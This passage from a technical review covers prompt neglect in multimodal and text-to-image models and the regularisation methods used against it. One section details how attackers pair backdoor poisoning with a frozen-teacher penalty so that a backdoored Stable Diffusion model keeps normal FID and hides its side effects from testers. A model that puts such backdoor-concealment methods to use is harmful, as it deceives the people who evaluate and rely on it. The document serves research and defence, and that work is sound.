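Gradients can also differ in direction, so that a step which helps the model with one kind of data makes it worse at another. Javaloy, Meghdadi and Valera (2022), in *Mitigating Modality Collapse in Multimodal VAEs via Impartial Optimization*, studied this in variational autoencoders, which compress data into a latent and then reconstruct it. Their models reconstruct several kinds of data from shared weights. The gradient for those weights is proportional to a sum, with one term $g_d$ for each kind:

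$$\nabla_{\theta_{sh}}L=\nabla_{\theta_{sh}}y\,\sum_d g_d$$

Let $y$ be the last representation that all the kinds of input share. Suppose the desired change in $y$ is $(10,0)$ for the image and $(-1,1)$ for the caption. The sum is $(9,1)$, so the first coordinate moves the wrong way for the caption. The sum's dot product is $90$ with the image's desired change and $-8$ with the caption's, so a small step along the sum improves the image and makes the caption worse.

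If such conflicts cause collapse, adjusting the gradients should reduce it. Javaloy and colleagues tried this on data that combine a handwritten digit, a photographed house number and a text label. The table shows how often a model reproduced the right digit when given only one kind of data and asked to generate that same kind. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

| Model | Text, ordinary training | Text, adjusted gradients | House number, ordinary training | House number, adjusted gradients |
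|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVAE | 36.67% | 78.88% | 12.08% | 12.47% |
| MMVAE | 53.02% | 88.70% | 48.30% | 58.20% |
| MoPoE | 69.05% | 83.82% | 11.60% | 12.00% |

Text improved in all three models, but two of them still reproduced house numbers barely better than chance. Conflicting gradients explain much of why these models neglected text, but apparently little of why two of them failed on house numbers.

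A further test used tables of mixed data. Adjusting the gradients cut the error on categories from 0.158 to 0.065, while the error on counts rose from 0.058 to 0.083. Javaloy and colleagues estimated that counts produce much larger gradients than categories do, and so dominate ordinary training. The estimate fits the results, but they made it to explain those results, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction would be.

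A text-to-image model doesn't reconstruct its prompt, so its loss has no separate term for text. The nearest equivalent in backdoor training is a loss summed over groups of examples, such as clean, word-only and patch-only examples. These groups could produce conflicting gradients, but Wang and colleagues did not record the gradients.

### Shared neurons

Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that a model can lose an input when the same neurons represent useful features of one input and noise from another. The model can't suppress the noise without losing the useful features, so the noisy input contributes less and less. Their theory covers classifiers that encode each input separately and then combine the results in a network called the fusion head.

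The argument starts with the chance that a neuron serving several features mixes features from different inputs. With $m$ inputs, if encoder $i$ outputs $\dim f_i$ numbers and the smallest encoder outputs $\dim f_{\min}$, their first lemma puts that chance at no less than

$$m(m-1)\frac{(\dim f_{\min})^2}{\left(\sum_i \dim f_i\right)^2}$$

Chaudhuri and colleagues describe this as growing quadratically with the number of inputs. If all the encoders are the same size, though, the formula reduces to $1-1/m$ for $m$ inputs, which rises more and more slowly, from 0.5 for two inputs to 0.8 for five. The count also treats all pairs of features as equally likely to share a neuron.

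Another lemma shows that noise is more likely than a useful feature to share neurons with another input, provided the inputs carry sufficiently different information. The interference theorem covers the extreme case in which every neuron mixes inputs. There, a useful feature and a noisy one from the same input produce opposite activations and cancel, so the useful feature no longer helps lower the loss.

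The theorem applies to pairs of features that the paper calls conjugate. The definition requires at least one feature in the pair to have some predictive value, but it also requires the two features' mutual information with the label to add up to zero. Mutual information is never negative, so no pair can meet both conditions. The cancellation is therefore better read as a plausible mechanism than as a proven result.

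Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that a network shares neurons between features, even when it has others to spare, because gradient descent tends to find low-rank solutions, which use few independent directions. They argue that the rank of a layer's updates settles at a level set by the directions that most affect the layer's output. Packing several features into each direction keeps the rank low.

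Their bottleneck theorem is meant to show that training favours this packing. Let $\gamma$ be the number of features per dimension in some part of the weights, and $n$ the number of training steps. According to the theorem, the distance between that part and the matrix towards which training moves the weights is at most $\gamma^{-1/n}$. This bound is smaller for parts with more features per dimension, so Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude that training is more likely to settle there.

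The bound gives weak support for that conclusion. With four features per dimension, it is 0.25 after one step but 0.99 after a hundred, and it approaches 1 as training continues for any value of $\gamma$. It is therefore least informative at the end of training, when collapse matters. A smaller upper bound on a distance also doesn't prove that the distance itself is smaller.

The theorem also assumes that every feature carries the same amount of unique information about the label. Two triggers that always appear together meet this condition, because either one predicts the target and the other adds nothing. In ordinary image generation, however, a caption and a half-finished picture carry very different amounts of information.

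One remedy is to train the encoder for the neglected input to imitate the encoder for the dominant one. According to a final theorem by Chaudhuri and colleagues, this frees directions that the network can use to separate noise from useful features.

### Evidence for shared neurons

Chaudhuri and colleagues ran their main experiments on MIMIC-IV, a set of hospital records that includes clinical notes, lab values and diagnoses. They trained models to predict whether a patient would die within 90 days of discharge or return to hospital within 15 days. They trained the encoder for the neglected input either through the fusion head alone or with an additional loss on the encoder's own predictions. The gap in loss between these two methods grew as they added inputs.

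In a version with a different training objective, the encoder trained through the fusion head had a loss of 27.68 with two inputs and 167.30 with five. The other encoder's loss stayed between 5.33 and 9.55. Unequal gradients would also lead to a growing gap, because each extra input can reduce the error left for the neglected input.

A more specific test gave the neglected input extra weight, $\beta$, during training. If that input's features share crowded neurons, forcing the model to use them should lower the rank of the combined representation. The rank fell sharply once $\beta$ reached about 4. The same pattern appeared on avMNIST, a set of 1,500 images of digits paired with recordings of people saying the digits.

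Chaudhuri and colleagues repeated this test on MMVAE, a generative autoencoder trained to produce handwritten digits and house numbers. The rank fell from 477 with no extra weight to 96 at $\beta=8$, below the 198 of a model trained on one input. With their strongest remedy, it was still 395. This is their closest experiment to a text-to-image model, and they did not test a diffusion model.

They also tried to measure neuron sharing directly. They trained a small classifier to tell which input a set of weights came from, then applied it to the fusion head of a model with two inputs. Its average cross-entropy, a measure of error, was 5.66 for the ordinary model and 0.59 with the remedy. They interpreted a high value as uncertainty about which input a neuron serves. Under the usual definition, however, a classifier that assigned both inputs equal probability would score only 0.69. A score of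 5.66 suggests that the classifier was confidently wrong, perhaps because the fusion head's weights look unlike those it was trained on.

The rank results fit the theory better than this measurement does. Backdoor training is a simple way to test the theory on a diffusion model, because Wang and colleagues used LoRA, which limits the rank of the changes to each weight matrix. If crowding makes the patch harder to learn, raising that limit should help. A low limit can't be the whole explanation, since the model learned each patch with the same kind of fine-tuning when no word competed with it.

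### Lost image detail

Wang and colleagues' second hypothesis is that the model aligns text and image features imperfectly because their dimensions and statistics differ. They suggest that during joint training the model then discards fine image detail, including the patch, in favour of the more compact text.

The architecture makes this less convincing. InstructPix2Pix feeds the photograph's latent directly into the denoiser's first layer, without converting it into the same kind of representation as the text. The clean examples also required the model to reproduce the photograph in detail, which would be hard if training discarded that detail. The model could still keep the patch's pixels without using them as a signal.

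One input can also win without misalignment. *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) trained classifiers on two identical copies of an input, which have no mismatch in content or dimension, and many of the classifiers relied on one copy and ignored the other. Misalignment might still explain why text won every time in Wang and colleagues' experiments, since neither of two identical copies has an advantage over the other.

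If the model can't detect the patch, OR poisoning should also make it draw cats for some clean photographs. At a rate of 10%, clean examples make up 70% of the training set and patch-only examples 10%. The model couldn't tell these two groups apart, and one in eight of their examples has the cat as its correct output. A model that fitted these data well would therefore draw a cat for about one clean photograph in eight, leaving aside the effect of guidance.

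Wang and colleagues' scores don't show whether this is true. The total effect of both triggers at 10% was 4% to 11% smaller under OR than under AND poisoning. Cats on clean photographs would reduce it by about an eighth, but a less reliable trigger word would also reduce it. Counting the cats on clean photographs would answer the question.

### What the clean task leaves free

The copying task interfered with learning to respond to the patch. A patch-only example trains the model to discard the photograph, while a clean example trains it to reproduce the whole photograph. This conflict doesn't arise for the word in the caption, because no clean example links the caption to a particular change in the output.

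The word's advantage should therefore shrink with real edits, and might reverse if the caption determined the whole output and the photograph were irrelevant.

Text can win even when the model needs it for clean examples, though. Walmer and colleagues found that the trigger in the question usually won in models that answer questions about pictures, and those models need the question for their clean examples. The copying task may have strengthened the collapse in the editing models without being its only cause.

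### Uniform pictures in image generators

The training data can also determine which part of a prompt wins. Jeong and Lee (2025), in *Dominant vs. Dominated*, studied prompts with two concepts, such as "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster", for which Stable Diffusion tends to draw the castle and leave out the coaster. They suspected that a concept dominates when its training pictures are uniform. Photographs of the castle look much alike, whereas coasters come in many shapes and colours.

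To test this, they fine-tuned the denoisers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 on new concepts such as "sks castle", keeping the text encoder fixed. For each concept they built five sets of 120 pictures, from sets of nearly identical pictures to more varied ones. They then tested the models on 100 prompts that paired the new concept with something else, such as a fountain, using ten seeds per prompt.

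A vision-language model answered five yes-or-no questions about each concept in each picture. If $C_1$ is the number of yes answers for the new concept and $C_2$ the number for its partner, the dominance score is

$$\frac{C_1(5-C_2)}{25}\times100$$

Five yes answers for the castle and one for the fountain give a score of 80. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average score for the mountain concept was 29.93 points lower with the most varied pictures than with the most uniform ones. In version 2.1, it was 7.29 points lower. The trend was statistically significant in five of the six combinations of model and concept. Jeong and Lee found similar trends for a cartoon character and an artist's style.

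This is good evidence about cause because the experiment changed the variety of the pictures but kept their number and the test prompts the same. The result also fits the idea of consistent gradients. Uniform pictures should move the weights in similar directions, while the effects of varied pictures partly cancel.

Attention maps showed the imbalance from the first denoising step. In 84% of 300 prompts chosen for strong dominance, the dominant concept received the most attention in a group of low-resolution layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 54% in version 2.1. Shifting attention towards the weaker concept during the early steps reduced the average dominance score only slightly, from 80.08 to 74.76, so attention probably isn't the main cause, unless the adjustment was too weak.

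In this experiment, words compete within one prompt, so it doesn't show why a model would follow text over a picture. The training pictures for a backdoor with one fixed target are extremely uniform, which could help the trigger override the other words. But Wang and colleagues' word and patch both led to the same cat, so the uniformity of the target can't explain why the word won over the patch.

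### How to separate the explanations

Of these experiments, only Jeong and Lee's tested a cause in diffusion models. The evidence for unequal or conflicting gradients and for shared neurons comes from classifiers and autoencoders.

The most informative measurement during OR poisoning would be to compute the gradients $g_T$, $g_I$ and $g_C$ at regular intervals from word-only, patch-only and clean examples, using the same weights, photographs, noise and timesteps. If unequal gradients explain why one input wins, $g_T$ should be larger than $g_I$ at the beginning. If the copying task interferes with learning the patch, the cosine between $g_I$ and $g_C$ should be more negative than that between $g_T$ and $g_C$.

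The measurement has to start with the first training steps. Once the model has learned the word, its error on word-only examples is small, so $g_T$ shrinks and the neglected patch can have the larger gradient. A ratio taken late in training could therefore misidentify which input is winning. *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* (2026) notes that most methods for detecting imbalance rely on signals tied to the joint training objective, such as gradient ratios.

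Gradients can also mislead in models that generate images. *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding--Generation Trade-off?* (2026) tested such measures in models that both interpret and generate pictures. Differences in gradient size were a sign that generation had failed, but did not indicate that the gradients pointed in conflicting directions. The measurement therefore needs to go with experiments that change one suspected cause at a time:

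| Suspected cause | Test during OR poisoning | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal gradients | Scale up the gradient from patch-only examples | The patch gains influence |
| An early lead for text | Train on the patch first, then add the word while keeping the patch examples | The patch keeps its influence |
| Shared neurons | Raise the rank limit in LoRA | The patch gains influence and neurons mix the inputs less |
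| Lost image detail | Train a small classifier to find the patch in the denoiser's activations | The classifier fails |
| A clean task that doesn't need text | Replace copying with real edits | The word loses some of its advantage |

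## Regularisation that holds a model close to its clean original

Someone fine-tuning a model can guard against prompt neglect without knowing which of these causes is responsible. If the original model follows its prompts, training can penalise the fine-tuned model for departing from the original. Researchers have used this kind of penalty in personalisation, reward training and safety training, and attackers have used it to keep a backdoored model working normally. None of the experiments below tested whether it prevents backdoor modality collapse.

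### The penalty and its price

The common form adds to the task's loss the squared difference between the trained denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$ and a frozen teacher $\hat\epsilon$, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z,c,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\hat\epsilon(z_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The average runs over ordinary prompts $c$ and noisy latents $z_t$. Keeping the prediction for each prompt close to the teacher's also limits how much the differences between predictions can change. If the trained denoiser stays within a distance $\delta$ of the teacher on two prompts, the distance between its two predictions differs from the teacher's by at most $2\delta$.

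Guidance magnifies whatever error remains. If the prompted and empty-prompt predictions are each off by $\delta$, the combined prediction at a guidance scale $s$ can be off by $(2s-1)\delta$, which is $14\delta$ at a scale of 7.5. The penalty should also cover the empty prompt, because the guidance gap is the difference between these two predictions.

The weight matters when the task and the penalty pull in opposite directions. Suppose the original denoiser's predictions for two prompts differ by 1, and the task alone would shrink that difference to 0. If $g$ is the difference after training, the simplest loss with both pulls is

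$$g^2+\lambda(g-1)^2$$

Setting the derivative, $2g+2\lambda(g-1)$, to zero gives $g=\lambda/(1+\lambda)$.

| $\lambda$ | Share of the gap that survives | Task error that remains ($g^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

No finite penalty weight keeps the whole gap, and a weight that keeps most of it leaves most of the task unlearned. This is the worst case, where the task loss and the penalty act on the same prompts. If the task changes the output for some prompts and the penalty covers others, a large enough network can satisfy both without a trade-off. The choice of prompts for the penalty therefore matters as much as its weight.

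### Personalisation and language drift

The idea came into wide use in 2022 with personalised models. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned image generators on three to five photographs of one subject. Each caption combined a rare token with the name of the subject's class, such as "a [V] dog". Because the caption contained the ordinary word "dog", training also changed the meaning of that word. The model slowly forgot how to draw other dogs, an example of language drift.

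Their remedy, prior preservation, uses pictures that the original model generates before fine-tuning starts, about 1,000 of them for the prompt "a dog". Training then mixes these with the user's photographs:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[w_t\lVert\hat{x}_\theta(\alpha_t x+\sigma_t\epsilon,c)-x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,w_{t'}\lVert\hat{x}_\theta(\alpha_{t'}x_{\text{pr}}+\sigma_{t'}\epsilon',c_{\text{pr}})-x_{\text{pr}}\rVert_2^2\right]$$

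In this version the network $\hat{x}_\theta$ predicts the clean picture instead of the noise, and $w_t$ weights the timesteps. The first term is computed on the user's photographs $x$, and the second on the generated pictures $x_{\text{pr}}$ with their caption $c_{\text{pr}}$. Ruiz and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1.

The second term uses the teacher's pictures but not its predictions. The best denoiser for a large set of pictures from one model is roughly that model, so prior preservation approximates matching the teacher's predictions, but for only one prompt.

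Ruiz and colleagues tested the term on 15 subjects with Imagen, a Google model. They measured average similarity to the user's subject with DINO, a network that turns a picture into a vector.

| Measure | Without prior preservation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the subject when the prompt asks for the subject | 0.712 | 0.684 |
| Similarity to the subject when the prompt asks for any member of the class | 0.664 | 0.493 |
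| CLIP match between picture and prompt | 0.306 | 0.308 |

Without the prior preservation term, asking for any dog gave pictures almost as similar to the user's dog as asking for that particular dog. The difference in similarity was 0.048, and prior preservation widened it to 0.191. The comparison is rough because the prompts for the subject also asked for new scenes and accessories, which lowers the similarity. The table also lacks a value for the original model, so it doesn't show how much drift remained.

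The CLIP match hardly changed, even though the model had lost much of the distinction between "a dog" and "a [V] dog". A tester who used only prompts about the new subject would have missed the damage.

Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*, found the same drift when they taught Stable Diffusion the word "moongate", a circular garden gate. Afterwards, the prompt "photo of a moon" produced pictures that looked like moongates. Their method, Custom Diffusion, trains only the matrices that turn text into keys and values in cross-attention, and a new token where the concept needs one. Restricting training in this way did not alone prevent the drift, so they also trained on 200 real pictures from LAION-400M whose captions resembled the new concept's.

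They then used KID to compare the models' pictures with 500 real pictures of similar concepts. Like FID, KID measures the distance between two sets of pictures, so a lower score is better. The original model scored 22.27.

| Pictures added to training | KID (×1,000) | CLIP match on prompts for the new concept |
|---|---|---|
| 200 real pictures | 20.96 | 0.795 |
| None | 32.64 | 0.799 |
| Generated pictures, as in DreamBooth | 34.70 | 0.791 |

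By this measure, real pictures prevented the drift and generated ones didn't help. The test is biased towards real pictures, though, because the 500 comparison pictures also came from LAION-400M. A model that kept every distinction between words but drew in the original model's style would score worse. The CLIP match again did not reflect the forgetting.

Kumari and colleagues also used the original model as an anchor when merging two separately learned concepts. They looked for a new matrix $W$ that gives exactly the fine-tuned outputs $V$ for the new concepts' captions $C$, and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original matrix $W_0$ on about 1,000 random captions $C_{\text{reg}}$:

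$$\min_W\lVert WC_{\text{reg}}^{\top}-W_0C_{\text{reg}}^{\top}\rVert_F\quad\text{subject to}\quad WC^{\top}=V$$

This puts the task first and uses the original model to determine everything else. The formula has an exact solution, which takes about two seconds to compute. The merged models matched their prompts about as well as models trained on both concepts together (0.800 against 0.801), but that comparison did not measure forgetting.

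Pictures of ordinary dogs do not directly constrain the new token, because their captions don't contain it. *Mitigating Semantic Collapse in Generative Personalization with Test-Time Embedding Adjustment* attributes the loss of the rest of the prompt to this missing constraint, which lets the token's learned vector drift in both direction and length. Its method adjusts the vector when the model generates a picture and leaves training unchanged.

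### A version for token-by-token models

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CoAR*, adapted prior preservation to Lumina-mGPT, a model with seven billion parameters that generates images token by token. They froze all its original weights and trained only a few vectors, which they inserted among the text and image tokens in the first nine layers. The original model supplied six to eight pictures of the subject's class, and the regulariser had two parts:

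$$L_{\text{DPP}}=\lambda_1L_{\text{next token}}+\lambda_2D_{\text{KL}}\left(p_{\text{frozen}}\,\Vert\,p_{\text{trained}}\right)$$

The first part of the regulariser, like DreamBooth's second term, trains the model on generated pictures, in this case by having it predict their tokens. The second part penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's token probabilities and those of a frozen teacher. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are identical. Wu and colleagues gave each part a weight of 0.5 and multiplied the whole regulariser by 0.01.

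| Training terms | Similarity to the subject (DINO) | CLIP match between picture and prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Subject loss only | 0.661 | 0.310 |
| With the dual regulariser | 0.690 | 0.297 |
| With a further term on the inserted vectors | 0.723 | 0.318 |

Wu and colleagues introduced the dual regulariser to reduce language drift, but it made the pictures match their prompts less well, though they looked more like the subject. The prompt match recovered only when they added a term that keeps the inserted image vectors near the average representation of the subject's photographs. They did not test that term without the dual regulariser, so the results don't show whether the regulariser contributed to the final score.

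They also did not measure language drift directly. Every original weight is frozen, so the model without the inserted vectors is exactly the original, and drift can occur only while the vectors are in place. Freezing the weights is therefore a stronger safeguard for ordinary prompts than any penalty.

### Reward training

Reward training teaches a generator to make pictures that another network scores highly. Some scorers, such as the LAION aesthetic predictor, rate only how attractive a picture is, without receiving the prompt. A generator can then raise its score by making the same kind of attractive picture whatever the prompt. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, show this happening in Stable Diffusion 1.5. As the aesthetic score rose, the pictures stopped showing what the prompts described and turned into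 abstract textures. They call this semantic collapse.

The usual remedy subtracts a KL penalty from the reward $r$. If $x_0$ is the finished picture, $p_\theta$ the trained model and $p'$ the original, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0)-\alpha\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\text{KL}}\left(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_t)\,\Vert\,p'(\cdot\mid x_t)\right)\right]$$

This penalty is the squared teacher penalty in another form. At each step both models draw the next latent from a Gaussian with the same variance $\sigma_t^2$, so the divergence is $\lVert\mu_\theta-\mu'\rVert^2/(2\sigma_t^2)$, where $\mu_\theta$ and $\mu'$ are the two means. Each mean is a linear function of the predicted noise, so the penalty equals the squared difference between the two models' noise predictions, multiplied by a weight that depends on the timestep. The main difference is that it applies to latents the model generates itself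 instead of noised photographs.

For a prompt $c$ and starting noise $x_T$, the best possible model under this objective is

$$p^*(x_0\mid x_T,c)\propto p'(x_0\mid x_T,c)\,e^{r(x_0)/\alpha}$$

Suppose the original model, given the prompt "a dog", draws a dog with probability 99.9% and an abstract texture with probability 0.1%. The dog gets a reward of 6 and the texture 8. With $\alpha=2$, the texture's probability rises to only 0.3%. With $\alpha=0.2$, it rises to 96%. The same would happen with every other prompt for which the texture had a similarly small probability, so a weak penalty can lead to prompt neglect.

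A KL penalty doesn't guarantee a good result. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues limited how often each method could query the aesthetic scorer. All the methods in the table had a KL penalty, including their own, SQDF. ImageReward is a network trained on human preferences to score how well a picture suits its prompt.

| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Diversity (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
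| PPO | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.47 |
| SEIKO-UCB | 7.49 | −1.08 | 0.40 |
| SEIKO-Bootstrap | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.36 |
| SQDF-UCB | 7.87 | 1.10 | 0.51 |
| SQDF-Bootstrap | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.49 |

SEIKO-Bootstrap and SQDF reached nearly the same aesthetic score, but their images differed greatly in how well they matched their prompts. Prompt neglect would produce both a poor match and low diversity, but these results don't prove it occurred, because Kang and colleagues did not compare matched prompts with shuffled ones.

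The way a method pursues the objective must matter, as well as the weight $\alpha$. A badly chosen weight could explain one bad result, but SQDF still gave the best trade-off in most comparisons in a separate experiment that tested it and penalised versions of two other methods at several values of $\alpha$.

One difference is that SQDF discounts the reward at noisy steps, multiplying it by $\gamma^{t-1}$, but leaves the KL penalty at full strength. With $\gamma=0.9$, as in the aesthetic experiments, and 50 steps, the reward's weight at the noisiest step is $0.9^{49}$, or about 0.6% of its weight at the final step. The original model therefore has the most influence early in sampling, when the layout forms.

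When Kang and colleagues removed the discount, the model eventually reached a higher aesthetic score, but prompt match and diversity fell significantly. They give a different explanation for why discounting helps, which is that early steps affect the final picture less and the method estimates the reward less accurately at those steps. Either explanation is a reason to consider a teacher penalty's strength relative to the task at each timestep as well as overall.

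### Keeping prompts apart in the text encoder

Even a model that stays close to the original on every prompt can lose the difference between similar prompts. Yousaf and colleagues found this in safety training, which fine-tunes the text encoder so that prompts for sexual content give harmless pictures. The denoiser stays frozen. Most such methods protect ordinary prompts by matching each one to its original vector:

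$$L_{\text{match}}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[1-\cos(u_i,v_i)\right]$$

Here $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the vectors that the trained and original encoders produce for the same ordinary prompt, and $B$ is the number of prompts.

Suppose "two dogs" and "three dogs" have vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.98. If training moves both to the point halfway between them, each has a similarity of 0.995 to its original. The loss is only 0.005, but the encoder can no longer distinguish two dogs from three. The earlier bound allows this, because a change of $2\delta$ can be as large as the distance between two similar prompts.

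Yousaf and colleagues therefore penalise changes in the arrangement of the vectors as well as their positions. Their method, SAGE, adds two terms to an existing safety method called DES. The first measures the spread of a batch of normalised prompt vectors $z^{(i)}$ around their mean $\bar z$, and penalises the encoder if the spread falls below the original's:

$$S=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert z^{(i)}-\bar z\rVert_2^2\qquad\qquad L_{\text{spread}}=\max(0,S_0-S_\theta)$$

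A spread of zero would mean that every prompt had the same vector, and the model would then ignore its prompt completely.

The second term preserves each prompt's neighbourhood. It takes the 15 most similar prompts under the original encoder and computes the similarity of each pair under both encoders. The loss is one minus the correlation between the two sets of similarities. Two prompts can move together without penalty, but an unrelated prompt can't easily replace a neighbour.

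In the experiment, Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder was trained on 6,911 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts. DES already includes the per-prompt penalty, so the difference between the last two columns comes from the added terms.

| Measure | Original | DES | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIFA, all questions | 76.3 | 71.6 | 75.4 |
| TIFA, food | 84.1 | 71.1 | 83.5 |
| TIFA, counting | 63.6 | 59.3 | 61.1 |
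| CLIP score (×100) | 26.5 | 25.5 | 26.4 |
| Spread relative to the original | 1 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Overlap with the original's nearest neighbours | 1 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Adversarial prompts that produced unsafe pictures | 67.6% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

SAGE recovered most of the lost TIFA score with almost no loss of safety. Under DES, the categories of prompt that lost the most spread also lost the most accuracy, with a correlation of −0.86. This correlation alone doesn't show that lost spread caused the errors. Adding the terms provides better evidence because it deliberately changed how the vectors were arranged.

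Adding only the spread term raised TIFA to 74.5, and adding only the neighbourhood term raised it to 76.0. Compared with the neighbourhood term alone, using both terms gave a slightly lower TIFA (75.4), but fewer adversarial prompts succeeded (1.2% against 1.7%). These differences are small, and Yousaf and colleagues give only one figure for each setting.

Preserving the original's neighbourhoods can also preserve behaviour that the training was meant to remove. In a smaller test, 4.3% of adversarial prompts succeeded against a plain version of the neighbourhood term. The final version adds the vector for "nudity" to each trained vector before it compares neighbours, and this cut the rate to 1.1%.

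The results on Stable Diffusion 2.1 were weaker. TIFA fell from 79.1 to 75.7, and 12.2% of adversarial prompts still succeeded. A rival method, AlignGuard, had a similar TIFA score of 75.9, but 36.5% of the prompts succeeded against it. There is no DES result for Stable Diffusion 2.1, so we can't tell how much the two terms helped.

SAGE guards against only one way a prompt can lose its influence. If someone fine-tunes the denoiser and leaves the encoder frozen, neither term changes, even if the denoiser learns to ignore every prompt. Defending against backdoors in the text encoder, such as those Chen and Zhu studied, would be a better use for SAGE, because these backdoors distort the prompts around the target. Yousaf and colleagues did not test SAGE on backdoors.

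### The same penalty in an attack

The most direct use of a frozen denoiser as a teacher is in a backdoor attack by Zhai and colleagues. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with equal weights on the backdoor loss and the teacher penalty, which corresponds to $\lambda=1$. The backdoor loss applied to prompts with the trigger and the penalty to prompts without it, so fine-tuning could largely minimise both. If both had applied to the same prompts, the result would have been a compromise between them.

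| Backdoor | Targets tested | FID on ordinary prompts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12.97 | – |
| Adds a patch | 3 | 13.00 to 13.44 | 88.5% to 98.8% |
| Swaps an object | 2 | 12.75 to 12.95 | 65.8% to 73.0% |
| Imposes a style | 3 | 13.16 to 13.25 | 60.1% to 75.7% |

One model with all three kinds of backdoor had an FID of 13.49 and success rates similar to those of the separate models. Someone who checked only FID would have had little reason to suspect any of them.

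FID doesn't measure whether images match their prompts, though, and Zhai and colleagues computed CLIP scores only for prompts with the trigger. The penalty probably preserved the model's use of ordinary prompts, because it acts on the model's predictions for those prompts, but the only direct evidence is example pictures.

They tested the penalty on the patch backdoor by comparing poisoning with and without the penalty, at several penalty weights and poisoning rates. The models trained with the penalty always had better FIDs, and they also reproduced the attacker's patch more accurately. So the penalty did not weaken the backdoor, and may have helped the model learn it.

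The penalty protected only the kinds of prompt it covered. In one experiment, Zhai and colleagues used a phrase of common words as the trigger and first trained a model without the penalty. The patch then also appeared when a prompt contained only some of those words. After they added a penalty that covered such partial matches, the patch appeared only with the full trigger in the examples they show, but they give no rates for either model. For ordinary fine-tuning, this result suggests that the penalty should cover prompts close to whatever the training changes. In the moongate example, those would include prompts about moons and gates.

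A teacher penalty on clean prompts therefore preserves the model's use of those prompts but does not directly limit what it does with triggered ones. The effective weight for triggered prompts is zero, so the formula $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ also gives zero. If the attacker's target is one fixed picture, the rest of a triggered prompt can lose all its influence while the penalty stays close to zero. A low penalty at the end of training is therefore not evidence that a model has no backdoor. The penalty can even make a backdoor harder to detect, because it can remove side effects that a tester might have noticed.

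### Removing a backdoor by further training

Ordinary fine-tuning can leave a backdoor intact for the same reason. Zhai and colleagues took a model with a patch backdoor and trained it for another 10,000 steps on normal captioned pictures. When the prompt contained the trigger, the model still reproduced the patch closely, with a mean squared error of 0.068. The training captions did not contain the trigger, so training never penalised the model for drawing the patch.

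The backdoor disappeared quickly when they put the trigger into the captions of normal pictures, in the same position as in the attack. The backdoor faded more slowly when the trigger was at random positions. This remedy works only for someone who has already found the trigger.

They also tried ONION, a filter that uses a language model to delete words that look out of place in a prompt. At its strictest setting, it cut the attack success rate from 97.8% to 17.8%, but FID rose from 13.00 to 18.86. Along with the trigger, the filter had removed words that the model needed.

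The frozen teacher must be a version of the model from before the suspect training. If a defender downloads a backdoored model and uses a copy of it as the teacher, the penalty will preserve the backdoor on any prompt that contains the trigger.

With a trusted teacher, a defender could apply the penalty to every caption in the new training data, including any poisoned by an attacker. Both terms would then act on the same prompts. With $\lambda=1$, the prediction for a triggered prompt would settle halfway between the teacher's and the attacker's, and a larger weight would keep it closer to the teacher's. Zhai and colleagues did not test this defence, which would also limit legitimate fine-tuning to the same degree because the penalty applies equally to poisoned captions and new concepts.

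## Regularisation that makes the model use every input

A frozen teacher can preserve only how the original model used the prompt, and someone who trains from scratch or starts from a suspect download has no trusted original. Other methods need no such teacher. They change the loss, the training examples or the network so that the model performs better in training when it uses each input. Researchers have tested most of these methods on classifiers and a few on image generators, but apparently none against backdoor modality collapse.

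### Penalising a model that ignores its prompt

The ordinary noise loss runs the denoiser only with the prompt that belongs to the picture. A contrastive loss also runs it with prompts that belong to other pictures, and penalises the model unless the matching prompt gives the best prediction. Lee, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Text to Image in Diffusion Models is Easier Than You Think*, turn the prediction error for a picture $x$ and a prompt $y$ into a score between 0 and 1:

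$$\ell(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)-\epsilon\rVert^2}{\tau(t)}\right)$$

Here $\tau(t)$ sets how quickly the score falls as the error grows. With $K$ prompts, of which $y_1$ is the match, the loss is

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\ell(x,y_1)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{\ell(x,y_j)}}$$

A model that ignores its text gives all $K$ prompts the same score, so its loss is $\log K$, or 1.386 for four prompts. Suppose $\tau=1$, the matching prompt gives an error of 0.2 and each of the other three gives 0.5. The matching prompt then scores 0.82, the others score 0.61, and the loss is 1.23. Scores stay between 0 and 1, so the loss for four prompts can't fall below 0.74, and the drop from 1.386 to 1.23 is about a quarter of the largest possible drop. If $\tau$ is much larger than the errors, every score is close to 1, and even a model that follows its prompt has a loss near $\log K$.

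Lee and colleagues argue that lowering this loss raises the mutual information between text and picture. Their derivation uses the negative error as the score, but this made training unstable, so the loss they train with applies an extra exponential to the negative error. The link to mutual information is therefore only approximate.

SoftREPA freezes the generator and trains fewer than a million added parameters. These are "soft tokens", learned vectors placed before the text tokens in some layers. The table shows results on captions from COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs.

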